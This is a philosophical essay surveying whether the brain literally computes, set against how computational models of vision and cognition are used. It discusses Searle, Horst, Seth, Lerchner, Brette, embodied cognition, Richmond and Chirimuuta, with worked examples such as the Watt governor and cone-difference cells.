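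According to Shagrir, Colin Klein (in a forthcoming article) and Neal Anderson and Piccinini (in a 2024 book) also deny that the choice of labels is part of a computational theory. One argument for this view is that swapping 0 and 1 throughout the table for OR produces the table for AND, so the two share a single structure. For example, Marr and Hildreth compared their zero-crossing detector to an AND gate, but it could equally be called an OR gate for silence, since it is silent whenever at least one of the cells feeding it is. Both descriptions are of the same fact about the cell, and we can explain how it finds edges just as well without the words AND and OR.

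The two arms can be treated in the same way. Pressure raises the voltage in one and lowers it in the other, and a description of the whole chain from sensor to arm explains why they move differently without mentioning content. Shagrir replies that the same indeterminacy can arise for the whole system, arm included. He also thinks that if a theory ignores labels, and so does not distinguish OR from AND, the mathematical function is not really part of the theory. This is awkward for anyone who, like Egan, explains capacities by the functions that systems compute.

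Ignoring labels does not remove another kind of indeterminacy, which comes from how physical states are grouped. Suppose a device has three voltage levels, and its output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise. If high counts as 1 and both medium and low count as 0, the device computes AND. If medium counts as 1 instead, it computes OR. The two descriptions group the voltages differently, so they differ in more than the names they give the states.

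In *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, Anderson and Piccinini explain their book's test for groupings, which requires each physical state to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it is paired with. The rock in the sun fails because its temperature reveals whether it has reached the first 1 or the second, and the label "1" doesn't. The three-level device also seems to fail when described as computing AND, because a low output reveals that both inputs were low, whereas an output of 0 from an AND gate is compatible with three different pairs of inputs. A description with three values would pass. Both labellings of Shagrir's original gate would also pass, because renaming two voltages neither adds nor removes information. The test therefore addresses grouping but does not settle the choice between AND and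 OR.

Anderson and Piccinini conclude that rocks and buckets of water do not compute at all, a stricter view than Chalmers's. In *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, a review of their book, Kersten (2026) praises its precision but notes that it has little to do with how cognitive scientists and neuroscientists build models. Most of the book's material comes from engineering and computer science.

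On other accounts, what a device computes can depend on facts outside it. Piccinini earlier appealed to the immediate causes and effects of a system's inputs and outputs. Shagrir reports that Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2025) go further and appeal to the environment, while still explaining computation by function rather than content. The three-level device, steering a small sea creature, might count as computing AND if its job was to send the animal upwards only in bright light, and OR if its job was to get the animal moving in any light. This avoids the need for a theory of content, but it has the odd consequence that moving an unchanged nervous system to a new environment could eventually change what it computes. On Curtis-Trudel's more relaxed view, a system has one computational identity relative to each scheme of labels, and none apart from such schemes.

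*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) also uses the gate to argue against the computational theory of mind. It infers that computation exists only for an observer, and that computational structure therefore can't be the basis of consciousness. This objection to the sufficiency claim works only if the labels are part of the structure. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) denies that they are, and distinguishes interpreting a system from the causal organisation that makes it an implementation. In the paper's words, "The labelling does not make the gate switch". That seems right, because the gate's output when both inputs are low doesn't depend on what people call the voltages.

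### What it would take for the brain to compute

The literal claim needs one of these accounts, or a better one, to have a definite meaning. The choice affects whether the lens and the ganglion cell count as computing. On Chalmers's account, both implement some computation, and the question is which one. On the mechanistic account, the lens doesn't compute, because its function is to bend light, and a device that worked on anything else couldn't perform that function. The cell might compute, if its function is to process firing rates by a rule that other materials could also follow. For Shagrir, the cell's firing would have to represent something, such as a difference in brightness at a certain place. Recordings that matched Marr's formula perfectly would support a specific computational description on Chalmers's account, but they would not establish the function that the mechanistic account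 requires or the content that Shagrir's requires.

Anderson and Piccinini believe that cognition involves computation in their demanding sense. They add that finding its physical signature in nervous systems is a task for empirical research, so they do not regard the literal claim as true by definition.

None of these disputes refutes the literal claim. Biologists have long disagreed about what a species is without concluding that tigers don't exist. Putnam's and Searle's arguments seriously weaken the simple mapping account, but a defender of the literal claim can abandon that account. Richmond thinks that computational explanation needs none of these accounts, but even that would make the literal claim unnecessary rather than false. To refute it, a critic would have to choose a reasonable account of computing and argue that the brain does not meet its conditions.

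## Arguments that the mind is not a computation, and what each leaves of the models

Most of the best-known objections to the computational theory of mind begin with something that minds have, such as understanding or experience, and conclude that computing could not supply it. Such an objection can be correct without undermining a computational explanation of how a system finds edges in an image. Objections that begin with how animals move and act threaten the models more.

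### Searle's Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. Suppose a man in a story is served a burned hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A program with some stored information about restaurants could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story leaves this out. Some researchers claimed that such a machine literally understood the story, and that its program explained how people understand stories. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) called these two claims "strong AI" and tried to refute them.

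Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules specify which characters to hand back in response to which others, and they identify the characters only by their shapes. Unknown to Searle, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the characters that come back answers. With good enough rules, the answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The argument is then:

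1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. In the room, Searle runs the program.
3. Searle does not understand a word of Chinese.
4. So running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

A better program would not weaken Searle's argument, because he could follow its rules too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions that large language models can now write college-level essays and pass graduate school entrance exams, but Searle assumed perfect answers from the start.

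Proponents of the systems reply reject the first premise. They argue that the person in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the scratch paper, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle answered that someone could memorise the rules and do all the work mentally, outdoors. The system would then be part of that person, who would still not understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't either. But parts of people do things that the people know nothing about. Your visual system, for example, registers differences between the images in your two eyes that you could not describe.

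The philosopher David Cole makes the same point with a thought experiment. Suppose each of Cole's neurons is conscious and aware of its own activity. The neurons might find it absurd that together they produce someone who understands English. Even if they all thought only in Chinese, Cole could still know English.

Searle also objected that the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers prove understanding is the point in dispute. The objection is fair, but it shows only that nobody has established that the system understands, so it doesn't refute the sufficiency claim.

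The Chinese room argument is even weaker against the literal claim. It requires that Searle really runs a program in the room, and a brain could likewise run programs but owe its understanding to something else. Searle denied that the brain produces understanding by running a program. He saw no reason to think that programs even contribute to it, but conceded that they might. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers to formulate and test hypotheses about the mind.

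If the rules were Marr and Hildreth's procedure for finding edges, and the slips of paper carried light intensities, someone following the rules would produce a correct list of edges without seeing anything. This counts against Marr's view that seeing is building such descriptions, but not against the explanation of why a change of sign in the filtered numbers marks the place where brightness changes fastest. That explanation holds both in the room and in an eye.

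### Horst on symbols

The characters in the room mean something only to people who read Chinese. In *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, the philosopher Steven Horst (1996) argues that this kind of dependence ruins a central part of Fodor's version of the computational theory of mind. On that version, to believe that cats purr is to stand in a certain relation to a sentence in the language of thought, and the belief is about cats because a symbol in the sentence means cats.

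Horst argues that what letter a mark is, how it may combine with others and what it stands for all depend on the conventions of the people who use it, or at least on how someone could interpret it. The shape P, for example, is one letter in English and a different one in Greek, and the word "gift" means poison in German. But conventions and interpretations involve thoughts that are themselves about things, so the computational theory of mind explains why thoughts are about things by relying on thoughts that are about things. If further symbols have to explain those thoughts, the explanation never ends.

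Searle and Kenneth Sayre had already argued that symbols get their meaning from minds. In a 1999 article, Horst reads them as making a claim about causes, that symbols have meaning because someone gave it to them. His own claim is about concepts, and he compares it with Aristotle's remarks on the word "healthy". Healthy food is food that helps make a body healthy, so it would be circular to explain what a healthy body is by saying it is built from healthy food.

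The best reply is that the symbols of cognitive science need only be digits in the mechanistic sense, such as high and low voltages, which a transistor responds to without relying on any human convention. This may save the idea that the brain processes symbols according to their form, but it doesn't explain what the symbols mean. A defender still has to say what makes a brain state about cats, perhaps that cats regularly cause it or that it evolved to guide behaviour towards them. Either account might work, but then the cause or the evolutionary history would explain the meaning, and calling the state a symbol would add nothing to the explanation.

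If Horst is right, thoughts do not get their content from mental symbols, so one ambitious version of the literal claim is false. The sufficiency claim is also doubtful, because a system could process symbols in all the right ways and still have no thoughts about anything. But the brain might still compute in the mechanistic sense. Horst does not believe that empirical research in cognitive science "stands or falls" with the philosophical theory, and he proposes a way of doing computational psychology without it. On his approach, computation no longer explains why thoughts are about things or shows that talk of beliefs and desires is scientifically respectable. Horst thinks psychology does not need computation to do either, because a science does not have to be reducible to a more fundamental one.

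Models of vision also seem able to do without the claim that the mind is a computation. The entry "−25" in Marr and Hildreth's program means a certain contrast because they wrote the program that way, and nobody assigned such a meaning to the firing of a ganglion cell. But a model of the cell only has to describe how its firing depends on the contrast, which physiologists can measure.

### Simulated brains and experience

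Other critics are concerned with consciousness, meaning what it is like to taste coffee or be in pain. They reject computational functionalism, which is the sufficiency claim applied to consciousness. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (Fitz, 2025) states a recent version of this claim, in which consciousness is a property of computational systems capable of second-order perception (roughly, perceiving one's own perceiving), whatever the systems are made of.

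A simulated storm gets nobody wet, but that doesn't show that the mind is not a computation, because some simulations do produce what they simulate. A simulated calculator, an example from the online discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, really does add. The neuroscientist Anil Seth accepts the general point, writing in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that a simulation is guaranteed to produce the thing simulated only if computation is sufficient for that thing. Computation is sufficient for addition but not for rain, and the dispute is over whether experience is more like addition or more like rain.

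Seth gives two reasons to think it is more like rain. The first is that brains, unlike computers, have no clean division between software and hardware. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals between neurons but passes freely through cell membranes, so silicon replacements would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons may fire partly to prevent damaging chemicals from building up, which ties their signals to their metabolism. If what a brain does can't be separated from what it is made of, there may be no program to copy.

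Seth's other reason is that experience seems closely connected to staying alive. Moods and emotions may depend on the brain's predictions about the state of the body, which help regulate things like blood pressure. This regulation extends down to single cells, which, unlike computers, constantly rebuild themselves. Seth therefore argues for biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

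Seth says these arguments make computational functionalism less plausible but don't disprove it. That seems right, because a brain's signals could depend on its chemistry in ways that make no difference to experience. In the commentary *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner adds that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

Seth leaves open whether brains compute, but his account of perception uses a model that looks computational. According to predictive processing, what we perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals, based on those signals and prior expectations. If you expect a mug to be 60 centimetres away, your eyes indicate 50, and the two sources are equally reliable, the best guess is 55. The brain is supposed to approximate such guesses by reducing its prediction errors. Seth points out that one can use the theory's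 equations as an algorithm, or claim only that they are a useful model of perception. He favours a third reading, in which perception consists in a continuous physical process that the equations describe but that is not a computation.

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's biological naturalism but thinks that extending predictive processing beyond perception is probably a mistake. One can therefore accept that only living things have experiences and reject the predictive model, or use the model without taking a position on whether machines can have experiences.

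### The abstraction fallacy

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has tried to show by logic alone that no program could produce experience. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, first posted in March 2026, argues roughly as follows:

1. A computation operates on a finite set of symbols.
2. Physical quantities such as voltages vary continuously, and only a conscious agent, whom Lerchner calls a mapmaker, can sort them into symbols.
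3. So there is no computation without a conscious agent.
4. So computation cannot be what produces conscious agents in the first place.

The fallacy in the title is mistaking an abstract description of a process for the process itself. Lerchner accepts that a transistor can settle at five volts on its own, but holds that only a mapmaker can make this state a symbol. For example, a device that steps through a series of voltages might be playing a melody, playing it backwards or listing share prices, depending on how someone reads it. Unlike Seth, Lerchner does not suggest that consciousness may require life, and accepts that an artificial system could be conscious, but only because of its physical make-up, not its program.

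Lerchner argues that adding cameras and motors to a computer would not help, because the program would still only process numbers. Bishop and Nasuto point out in *From Maps to Metabolism* that Searle had given much the same answer to people who proposed putting the Chinese room inside a robot.

The second premise is the weakest. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, describe a kind of computation that needs no mapmaker. The division of physical states into computational ones must be the system's own, meaning that it affects how the system behaves when someone interferes with it. If the rest of a chip responds the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 volts, that is a physical fact even if nobody calls both of them "1". Lerchner's melody shows that the voltages don't determine what they are about, but someone who thinks that experience depends on how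 a system's parts affect one another doesn't have to say what they are about.

Kanai and Ma also explain what a simulation would have to get right. In earlier work they had treated two states of a system as the same if every possible series of future inputs would lead to the same outputs. By that standard, an enormous table listing the right response to every series of inputs would be equivalent to a brain. They now also require that changes to the inner parts would affect one another in the same way. They conclude that if experience depends on this inner organisation, anything with that organisation has the experience, even if people call it a simulation. They do not claim that present computers have this organisation, but they argue that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation must say which part of it is missing.

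Bishop and Nasuto raise a familiar objection to the mechanistic account, that physical facts alone don't settle how to group a system's states, and add that these facts don't settle where its boundaries lie either. But hearts pump blood even though anatomists have some choice about where the heart ends and the blood vessels begin.

If Lerchner is right, the literal claim fails along with the sufficiency claim, because neither a brain nor a laptop computes anything apart from someone's description of it. Computational models could still serve as explanations. Lerchner gives the example of a chip that simulates photosynthesis accurately without making any glucose. A botanist could learn from the simulation how plants make glucose. Similarly, a model can explain how people judge distance without explaining why seeing feels like anything.

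### Does the brain have programs and codes?

In *Brains as Computers*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette (2022) is concerned more with what it would mean to find computation in a brain than with what computation could produce. He examines the terms borrowed from computing one by one. A program is a set of instructions that someone writes in advance, and a computer is a thing that one can program. Evolution writes nothing in advance, and a cat cannot program itself to play chess. The strengths of the connections between neurons are not a program either, because a program needs fixed machinery to run on, and everything in a brain changes.

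This shows that brains are not programmable computers, but many defenders of the literal claim never said they were. Brette's points about algorithms are a stronger objection to that claim. Something can obey laws without proceeding by elementary operations the way an algorithm does. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, for example, consists of equations for the voltage across a neuron's membrane, and the small steps by which a computer solves them have no counterpart in the membrane. To show that the brain runs an algorithm, researchers would have to find the algorithm's elementary operations in the brain. They usually look for symbols there by way of "neural codes", a notion that Brette also finds problematic.

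Neuroscientists say that the brain computes where a sound comes from, and Brette asks what this adds to saying that we can hear where it comes from. Anyone who means that the brain runs an algorithm has to show that it does, and anyone who means that the brain arrives at a representation of the location has to explain what makes brain activity a representation. Brette does not deny that an answer is possible, so he doubts the literal claim without rejecting it in every sense. He reports that Richards and Lillicrap regard the debate as a matter of semantics. They define a computer as physical machinery that can in theory compute any computable function. Brette replies that a large enough pile of electronic components would then be a computer, since one could in theory build any circuit from it.

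Brette doesn't object to mathematical models in general, and his criticism doesn't undermine the Hodgkin–Huxley model. But he thinks Marr's attempt to describe vision as a sequence of operations had limited success. Evidence that the brain doesn't go through the steps counts against a model of this kind, and the recordings that cast doubt on Marr and Hildreth's logic gates are such evidence.

### Coupling with the environment

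Embodied theories of cognition emphasise the role of the body but differ in how much they reject. Finley (2025), in *Embodied Cognition and the Grip of Computational Metaphors*, explains that mainstream theories keep mental representations. On one such theory, thinking of an apple involves partly reactivating the processes by which one sees and tastes apples. Such a theory still calls for models of thinking, but changes what they should contain. More radical theories do without representations. Anthony Chemero's 2009 book *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* defends this position. It uses equations to describe how brain, body and surroundings change together, and draws on James Gibson's view that animals directly perceive opportunities for action.

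A favourite illustration, which the philosopher Tim van Gelder made well known in 1995, is the governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. An engineer could do this job in steps by measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, calculating a correction and adjusting the steam valve. Watt's governor has two weighted arms hanging from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and narrow the valve, which slows the engine. At a constant speed, the angle θ between the arms and the vertical satisfies

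cos θ = g/(lΩ²),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and Ω is the spindle's rate of turning. Faster turning makes cos θ smaller and so raises the arms. The speed affects the angle and the angle affects the speed, both all the time, so there is no moment at which the governor takes a reading and works out what to do.

The radical argument is that perception and action are coupled, so that what an animal sees and how it moves continuously affect each other. If so, there is no stage at which the brain works out a description of the scene from an image and passes it on to guide action. A model of how the brain gets from image to description would then explain a process that doesn't happen.

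A fielder, for example, can catch a high ball without knowing where it will land. Calculating the landing place would require estimates of the ball's distance, speed and direction. If air resistance is ignored and the ball flies for a time T with horizontal speed u, then after a time t its height is ½gt(T − t) and its horizontal distance from the landing place is u(T − t). For someone standing at the landing place, the tangent of the ball's angle above the horizon is the height divided by that distance, or gt/2u, which increases at a constant rate. If the tangent increases faster and faster, the ball will land behind the fielder, and if its increase slows down, the ball will land in front. A fielder who runs so as to keep the rate constant will therefore reach the ball.

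A defender of computational models can reply that the fielder must still detect whether the rise is speeding up, and that we can ask how the visual system does so. It might even work like Marr and Hildreth's model, since a rise at a constant rate has a second difference over time of zero. Critics like Chemero can answer that this detection is just more coupling, like the swing of the governor's arms. But the arms' angle does seem to stand for the engine's speed, since the speed affects the valve only through the angle. Coupling also explains less when the relevant part of the world is absent, as when someone lying in bed works out a new route to the station.

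If the radical critics are right about vision, Marr and Hildreth's mathematics will still be true of images, but it will describe how to perform a task that animals don't perform. This need not follow even if Searle, Horst, Seth and Lerchner are all right. The radical argument may well undermine more of the modelling claim for some capacities than for others, and experiments can help to decide how much. For example, if fielders cannot say where a ball will land when they have to stand still, they probably don't calculate its landing place when they run.

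## Computation as borrowed mathematics and as analogy

Physicists use calculus to work out the path of a thrown stone without inferring that the stone does calculus. If computational models describe the brain in a similar way, researchers can keep the models without first deciding whether the brain literally computes. Horst and Richmond have each developed this idea. In *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*, Chirimuuta takes the related view that neuroscientists combine mathematics with an analogy between brains and computers.

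### What mathematics did for physics and chemistry

Horst argues that mental symbols can't explain why thoughts are about things, then asks what else computer science could do for psychology. He points to two features that physics and chemistry gained as they matured: exact mathematical description and connections with neighbouring sciences, especially where one science explains another's findings in terms of smaller parts.

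In astronomy, exact description took a long time. Copernicus had the planets move around a point near the Sun, but still built their paths out of circles on circles, and used more of them than Ptolemy had. Kepler found that the paths are ellipses. For Horst, the particular shape is unimportant, and what mattered was that formulas of one kind described the motion of every planet exactly. Newton then brought planets and falling apples under the same law, by which two bodies attract each other with a force

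F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as an apple on a tree is, so its acceleration towards the Earth should be 60², or 3,600, times smaller than the apple's. The apple accelerates at 9.8 metres per second per second, which gives about 0.0027 for the Moon. The size of the Moon's orbit and the time it takes to go round give the same figure.

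Newton's calculations don't depend on what gravity is, and he never managed to explain how one body can pull on another across empty space. Descartes had tried to explain gravity by particles pushing against one another, but physicists abandoned his physics in favour of Newton's. Horst concludes that Newton's mechanics was good science even though it left the nature of gravity open.

Chemists had exact laws long before they could connect them to physics. By 1869, when Dmitri Mendeleev was working on the periodic table, they knew which elements combine and in what proportions, such as one carbon atom with four hydrogen atoms. The explanation in terms of electrons came only in the twentieth century. So did most of the links to biology, including the discovery of the structure of DNA, the molecule that genes are made of.

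### What computer science might do for psychology

Psychologists have few exact laws of thinking, and they know little about which brain processes underlie which thoughts. Horst suggests that computer science could make psychology more exact by providing precise languages for describing algorithms. Computers also show that physical mechanisms can carry out a great many algorithms, so psychologists can describe thinking in these languages without describing something physically impossible.

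Suppose someone wishes that they believed their neighbour to be trustworthy. Horst writes this state as

WISH [BELIEF [my neighbour is trustworthy]].

A whole mental state can be part of another, as when a person remembers having had a wish. A rule that allows this is recursive, meaning that it can apply to its own results, and computer scientists know a lot about such rules. Other rules specify when a state is accurate. You can seem to remember seeing a unicorn without ever having seen one, but the memory is accurate only if you saw one.

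Describing the form of a mental process leaves open what carries it out, which could be silicon chips, nerve cells, gears or even an immaterial soul. But neuroscientists who know the form can look for parts of the brain with a matching organisation. For instance, the firing of one type of nerve cell might correspond to pain, but Horst thinks it could not correspond to a judgement, which has more structure. He compares a careful description of a mental process to "a hastily scribbled map" of the brain.

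None of this explains why the wish is about a neighbour. Horst distinguishes two ways of relating minds to the rest of nature. Strong naturalization would derive facts about what people think from facts that do not involve thought, just as someone with enough mechanics and mathematics could derive thermodynamics from the mechanics of colliding particles without having heard of thermodynamics. Weak naturalization only identifies the bodily processes that go with particular mental states. For example, a scientist can report that certain nerve fibres fire whenever someone is in pain without deciding whether the firing is the pain, causes it or merely accompanies it. Horst doubts that anyone will achieve strong naturalization, but argues that psychology can make progress with the weak kind, as most sciences have.

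Horst rejects the sufficiency claim. Thermodynamics and the mathematical theory of communication share a formalism, although one is about heat and the other about messages. In the same way, a system could share the formal structure of someone's thoughts without having thoughts about anything. Horst leaves open whether computational psychology will succeed. Thinking may turn out to have a form that no digital machine, or even no physical system, could have.

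But suppose it succeeds, and neuroscientists find brain mechanisms with the structure the models describe. On Chalmers's account, a system implements a computation by having that structure, so the literal claim would be true in his sense. Horst's proposal therefore does more to free psychologists from explaining content than from the literal claim. The comparison with gravity has the same limit. Newton asserted that bodies attract one another without knowing why. A psychologist who followed his example could assert that the brain computes and leave open why its computing gives anyone thoughts.

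### Treating traffic as a fluid

Richmond tries to make it irrelevant whether the brain is literally a computer by treating computational explanations as cases of domain transfer, in which people use tools from one field in another. Philosophers have usually assumed that these explanations work because the brain is a computer, and that understanding them therefore requires a theory of what makes something a computer. In another case of domain transfer, hospital teams have copied Formula 1 pit crews to improve how they hand over patients from surgery to intensive care. We can understand why this helps without a theory of what makes something a racing car.

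Engineers also model traffic jams with the mathematics of fluids. Suppose that cars approach a jam at 90 kilometres per hour, with 20 cars on each kilometre of road. Each hour, 20 × 90 = 1,800 cars pass any given point on this stretch. In the jam there are 100 cars per kilometre, moving at 10 kilometres per hour, so only 1,000 pass each point in an hour. Cars don't vanish, so the jam must grow, and its back edge moves towards the oncoming traffic at

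(1,800 − 1,000)/(100 − 20) = 10 kilometres per hour.

The same reasoning gives the speed of a surge of water moving up a channel. Modelers can apply it to cars without deciding whether traffic is literally a fluid.

Cognitive scientists mostly want to explain capacities, such as recognising a face, by the causal organisation inside the head. According to Richmond, this requires both a formalism for describing that organisation and concepts for asking useful questions about how it supports the capacity. The formalism alone isn't enough. We might use particle physics to describe a brain in great detail, but it would be hard to say in those terms that someone can memorise a list of words, let alone ask how.

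Cognitive scientists borrow formalisms such as Turing machines, other automata, artificial neural networks and wiring diagrams, which make it easy to ignore detail. An engineer who calls a high current in a wire 1 and a low current 0 can ignore small variations in the current. McCulloch and Pitts treated the nerve impulse the same way, because a neuron either fires or doesn't. Today's models use more complicated functions, but they still replace most of the facts about a cell with mathematics that people already understand. Researchers can string these functions together into an algorithm that leads from a stimulus to a response, or combine them in a hierarchy, such as one that goes from lines to shapes to dogs and cats.

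The concepts come partly from what computer scientists know about these formalisms, such as how many steps an algorithm takes and how quickly that number grows with the size of the problem. Richmond mentions research on navigation and route planning, which considers how much computation a task requires. Someone with ten errands could run them in 3,628,800 orders, so a model in which people compare every route is unlikely to be right. Researchers would have trouble raising this objection if they described the brain only in terms of cells and chemicals.

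### Subtracting the response of one cone type from another's

L cones in the retina respond best to long wavelengths of light, and M cones respond best to somewhat shorter ones. A single cone can't distinguish a change in wavelength from a change in brightness, because either can make it respond more. Vision scientists describe certain ganglion cells, which receive signals that originate in the cones, as computing

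aL(λ) − bM(λ).

Here λ stands for the mixture of wavelengths in the light, L(λ) and M(λ) are the responses of the two cone types to it, and a and b are weights. Richmond uses this formula as an example of a computational explanation. Suppose that a is 1 and b is 1.2. With invented figures for the cones, the results are:

| Light | L | M | aL − bM | aL + bM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 60 | 20 | 36 | 84 |
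| Yellow | 60 | 50 | 0 | 120 |
| Dimmer yellow | 42 | 35 | 0 | 84 |
| Green | 40 | 60 | −32 | 112 |

The L cones respond equally to the orange light and the brighter yellow one, so L cones alone can't distinguish them. Subtracting distinguishes them and gives the yellow light the same value at both levels of brightness. Adding gives 84 for both the orange light and the dimmer yellow one, so an animal whose cells only added could confuse a change of colour with a change of brightness. The example explains a capacity without relying on any theory of what makes something a computer.

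The formula is arguably ordinary arithmetic that owes nothing to computer science, and Richmond accepts that this makes it a weaker case of computational explanation than some others. But researchers also describe the retina as following an algorithm, and they use ideas about efficient coding and data compression to explain why it might do so. On Richmond's view, explanations can be more or less computational, depending on how much they borrow from computer science.

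### What limits the borrowing

If someone uses a computational model without claiming that the brain computes, it may be unclear what they are claiming. As in the triviality problem, they could pair the moments of a rock's existence with the steps of an addition and say that their model fits the rock. Richmond replies that someone could do the same with a calculus model of the solar system, and that no astronomer would accept it. What a scientific model represents is not arbitrary, even if philosophers disagree about what determines it. Existing knowledge of the brain also limits how a model can be interpreted. For example, a neuroscientist can sensibly match terms in a model of memory to the strengths of connections between neurons only if those connections play the role in memory that the model requires, which some researchers dispute.

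The comparison with astronomy postpones the problem, since Richmond offers no theory of how models represent. The restriction to relevant causes is more helpful because it excludes the rock, whose state at one moment doesn't produce the next in the way that the model of addition requires. But Chalmers denies that the rock implements the addition for nearly the same reason. Richmond has in effect moved this causal requirement from the definition of a computer to the standards for a good model.

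Another worry is that scientists could give computational explanations of anything, including planets and the weather. Richmond has no objection if they find this useful, but thinks they usually won't. Computer scientists developed their tools for systems that turn inputs into appropriate outputs efficiently, so we should expect the tools to work best on systems that a designer or natural selection has shaped to do that. If Chemero is right that cognitive scientists should study how animals and their surroundings affect each other, the tools will be less useful for brains as well. According to Richmond, that would count against using them, but it wouldn't show that the brain isn't a computer.

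Richmond denies that computational explanations depend on the literal claim, and calls it a mistake to treat computation as a property of the brain itself rather than a lens for looking at the brain. But Richmond stops short of rejecting the literal claim, and doesn't object to adding that whatever we successfully explain in computational terms is thereby a computer, as long as no one expects the addition to explain anything. In *Computational Externalism*, Richmond argues that the brain does have a computational structure, but only in relation to its environment.

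### The brain as like a computer

Chirimuuta objects to the idea that "the brain is a computer" must be either literally true or a mere metaphor, and therefore false. A neuroscientist can instead mean that the brain is like a computer in some respects, chosen to suit the research. The analogy is useful because we understand computers better than brains. In a computer, we can distinguish the circuits that process information from the fan and the power supply. Neuroscientists who think of the brain in a similar way can treat the firing of neurons as information processing and leave much of the cells' chemistry out of their models as "mere metabolic support".

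Horst thinks computer science might give psychology the kind of mathematics it lacks. In *Interpreting Neurocomputational Models*, Chirimuuta points out that Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist who had turned to biology, had already tried using mathematics without comparing the brain to a computing machine. In the 1930s, he worked on mathematical descriptions of processes such as the nerve impulse. The approach that McCulloch and Pitts began in 1943 soon overtook his work. They compared the brain to a machine that takes inputs, performs mathematical operations on them and produces outputs. Any mathematical model of the brain must leave out nearly all of the brain's measurable properties, and the comparison with a machine helps modelers decide which ones to keep.

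The analogy has limits, and Chirimuuta thinks scientists and philosophers should pay more attention to them. A computer program has a clear division between its inputs, its outputs and the computation in between, but a nervous system doesn't. When Marr wrote that ganglion cells compute the Laplacian of a Gaussian, he meant it literally. On Chirimuuta's reading, the cells resemble a filter that computes this function, in ways that matter for studying how we see edges. She considers it an advantage of the analogical reading that neuroscientists don't have to decide whether the cells meet the conditions for implementing a computation.

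It is less clear how far she rejects the literal claim. She denies that a model's success in predicting brain data is a good reason to believe the claim, and she finds it implausible that the brain is a digital computer, the kind she has in mind. She allows that brains may be more like analogue computers, which work with continuously varying quantities and in which a part's function depends more on its material. But Burnston (2024), reviewing her book in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, finds places where she says flatly that the real brain could not be a computer. He objects that this is hard to reconcile with her view that nobody can describe the brain except within some simplifying framework. He also objects that the book neglects analogue computation, although neuroscientists now often describe gradual changes in the activity of whole populations of neurons as computations.

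### Haptic realism

The analogical reading is part of a more general view of science, which Chirimuuta presents in *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*. Realists usually hold that the best theories describe things as they are independently of us. She thinks this standard is too high, because scientists everywhere rely on simplifications they know to be false. She calls her alternative haptic realism, where "haptic" refers to active touch. Someone who explores a lump of clay in the dark learns about a real object, but what they learn depends on how they press and turn it, and the pressing changes its shape. Scientists likewise handle and reshape the things they study, often so that people can control them, as in medicine.

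Marr and Hildreth took some of the simple cells in the visual cortex to be edge detectors. Burnston reports the criticism that researchers found simple cells mainly in animals that were under anaesthetic or not behaving normally. According to Haueis, in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, Chirimuuta regards the simple cell as an "ideal pattern", a simplified analogue of what happens in brains that scientists construct in the laboratory. She doesn't think that finding such a pattern justifies concluding that it exists in the brain independently of their investigations.

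In the same symposium, the philosopher Zoe Drayson replies that practical aims may affect how scientists acquire knowledge without affecting whether it is true of the world. A mining company searches for copper because it wants money, but the copper was there before the search. Drayson also argues, as Haueis reports, that realists can accept complicated and irregular theories if the brain is complicated and irregular. This second reply shows that a complex brain can have a true theory, but not that the simple models people actually use are true.

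### Calculators and compilers

Sprevak, in *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, agrees with Chirimuuta that computational models simplify the brain but denies that this makes them mere analogies, because we also use simplified models for things that literally compute. A pocket calculator is one of the clearest examples of something that literally computes, but describing it as computing addition simplifies what it does. The addition function covers every pair of numbers, while a calculator with an eight-digit display can't show the sum of 99,999,999 and 1. A calculator also stops adding if someone drops it in sea water.

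Sprevak's other example is the optimising compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular machine and rearranges it to run faster. A programmer might write a loop that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time. The compiler could replace the loop with the answer, 5,050. Real compilers make many such changes at once, and the result is often incomprehensible to anyone who doesn't know what the programmer was trying to do. People still say that the machine is running the programmer's code, and Sprevak takes this to be a literal description at the right level of simplification.

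In her reply to Sprevak, Chirimuuta accepts that idealisation alone is no evidence against the literal claim. But people build calculators so that their physical workings match the mathematics closely enough, and she asks why we should think that evolution has worked like a computer engineer. Sprevak suggests that animals must solve computational problems to survive and that natural selection favours brains that solve them. But an animal can solve a problem without computing the solution, as when a fielder gets to the right place to catch a ball without calculating where it will land. Chirimuuta also argues, as Seth does, that brains lack a digital computer's clean division between software and hardware. That would be a real difference, and biological evidence could confirm it or count against it.

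The compiler example also creates a difficulty for defenders of computational models. It supports saying that the machine computes the sum of the first hundred numbers, but gives less support to saying that it performs a hundred additions, because the compiler may have removed them all. Similarly, a model could be right about which function the brain computes and wrong about every step in between, but cognitive scientists usually want the steps to be right too.

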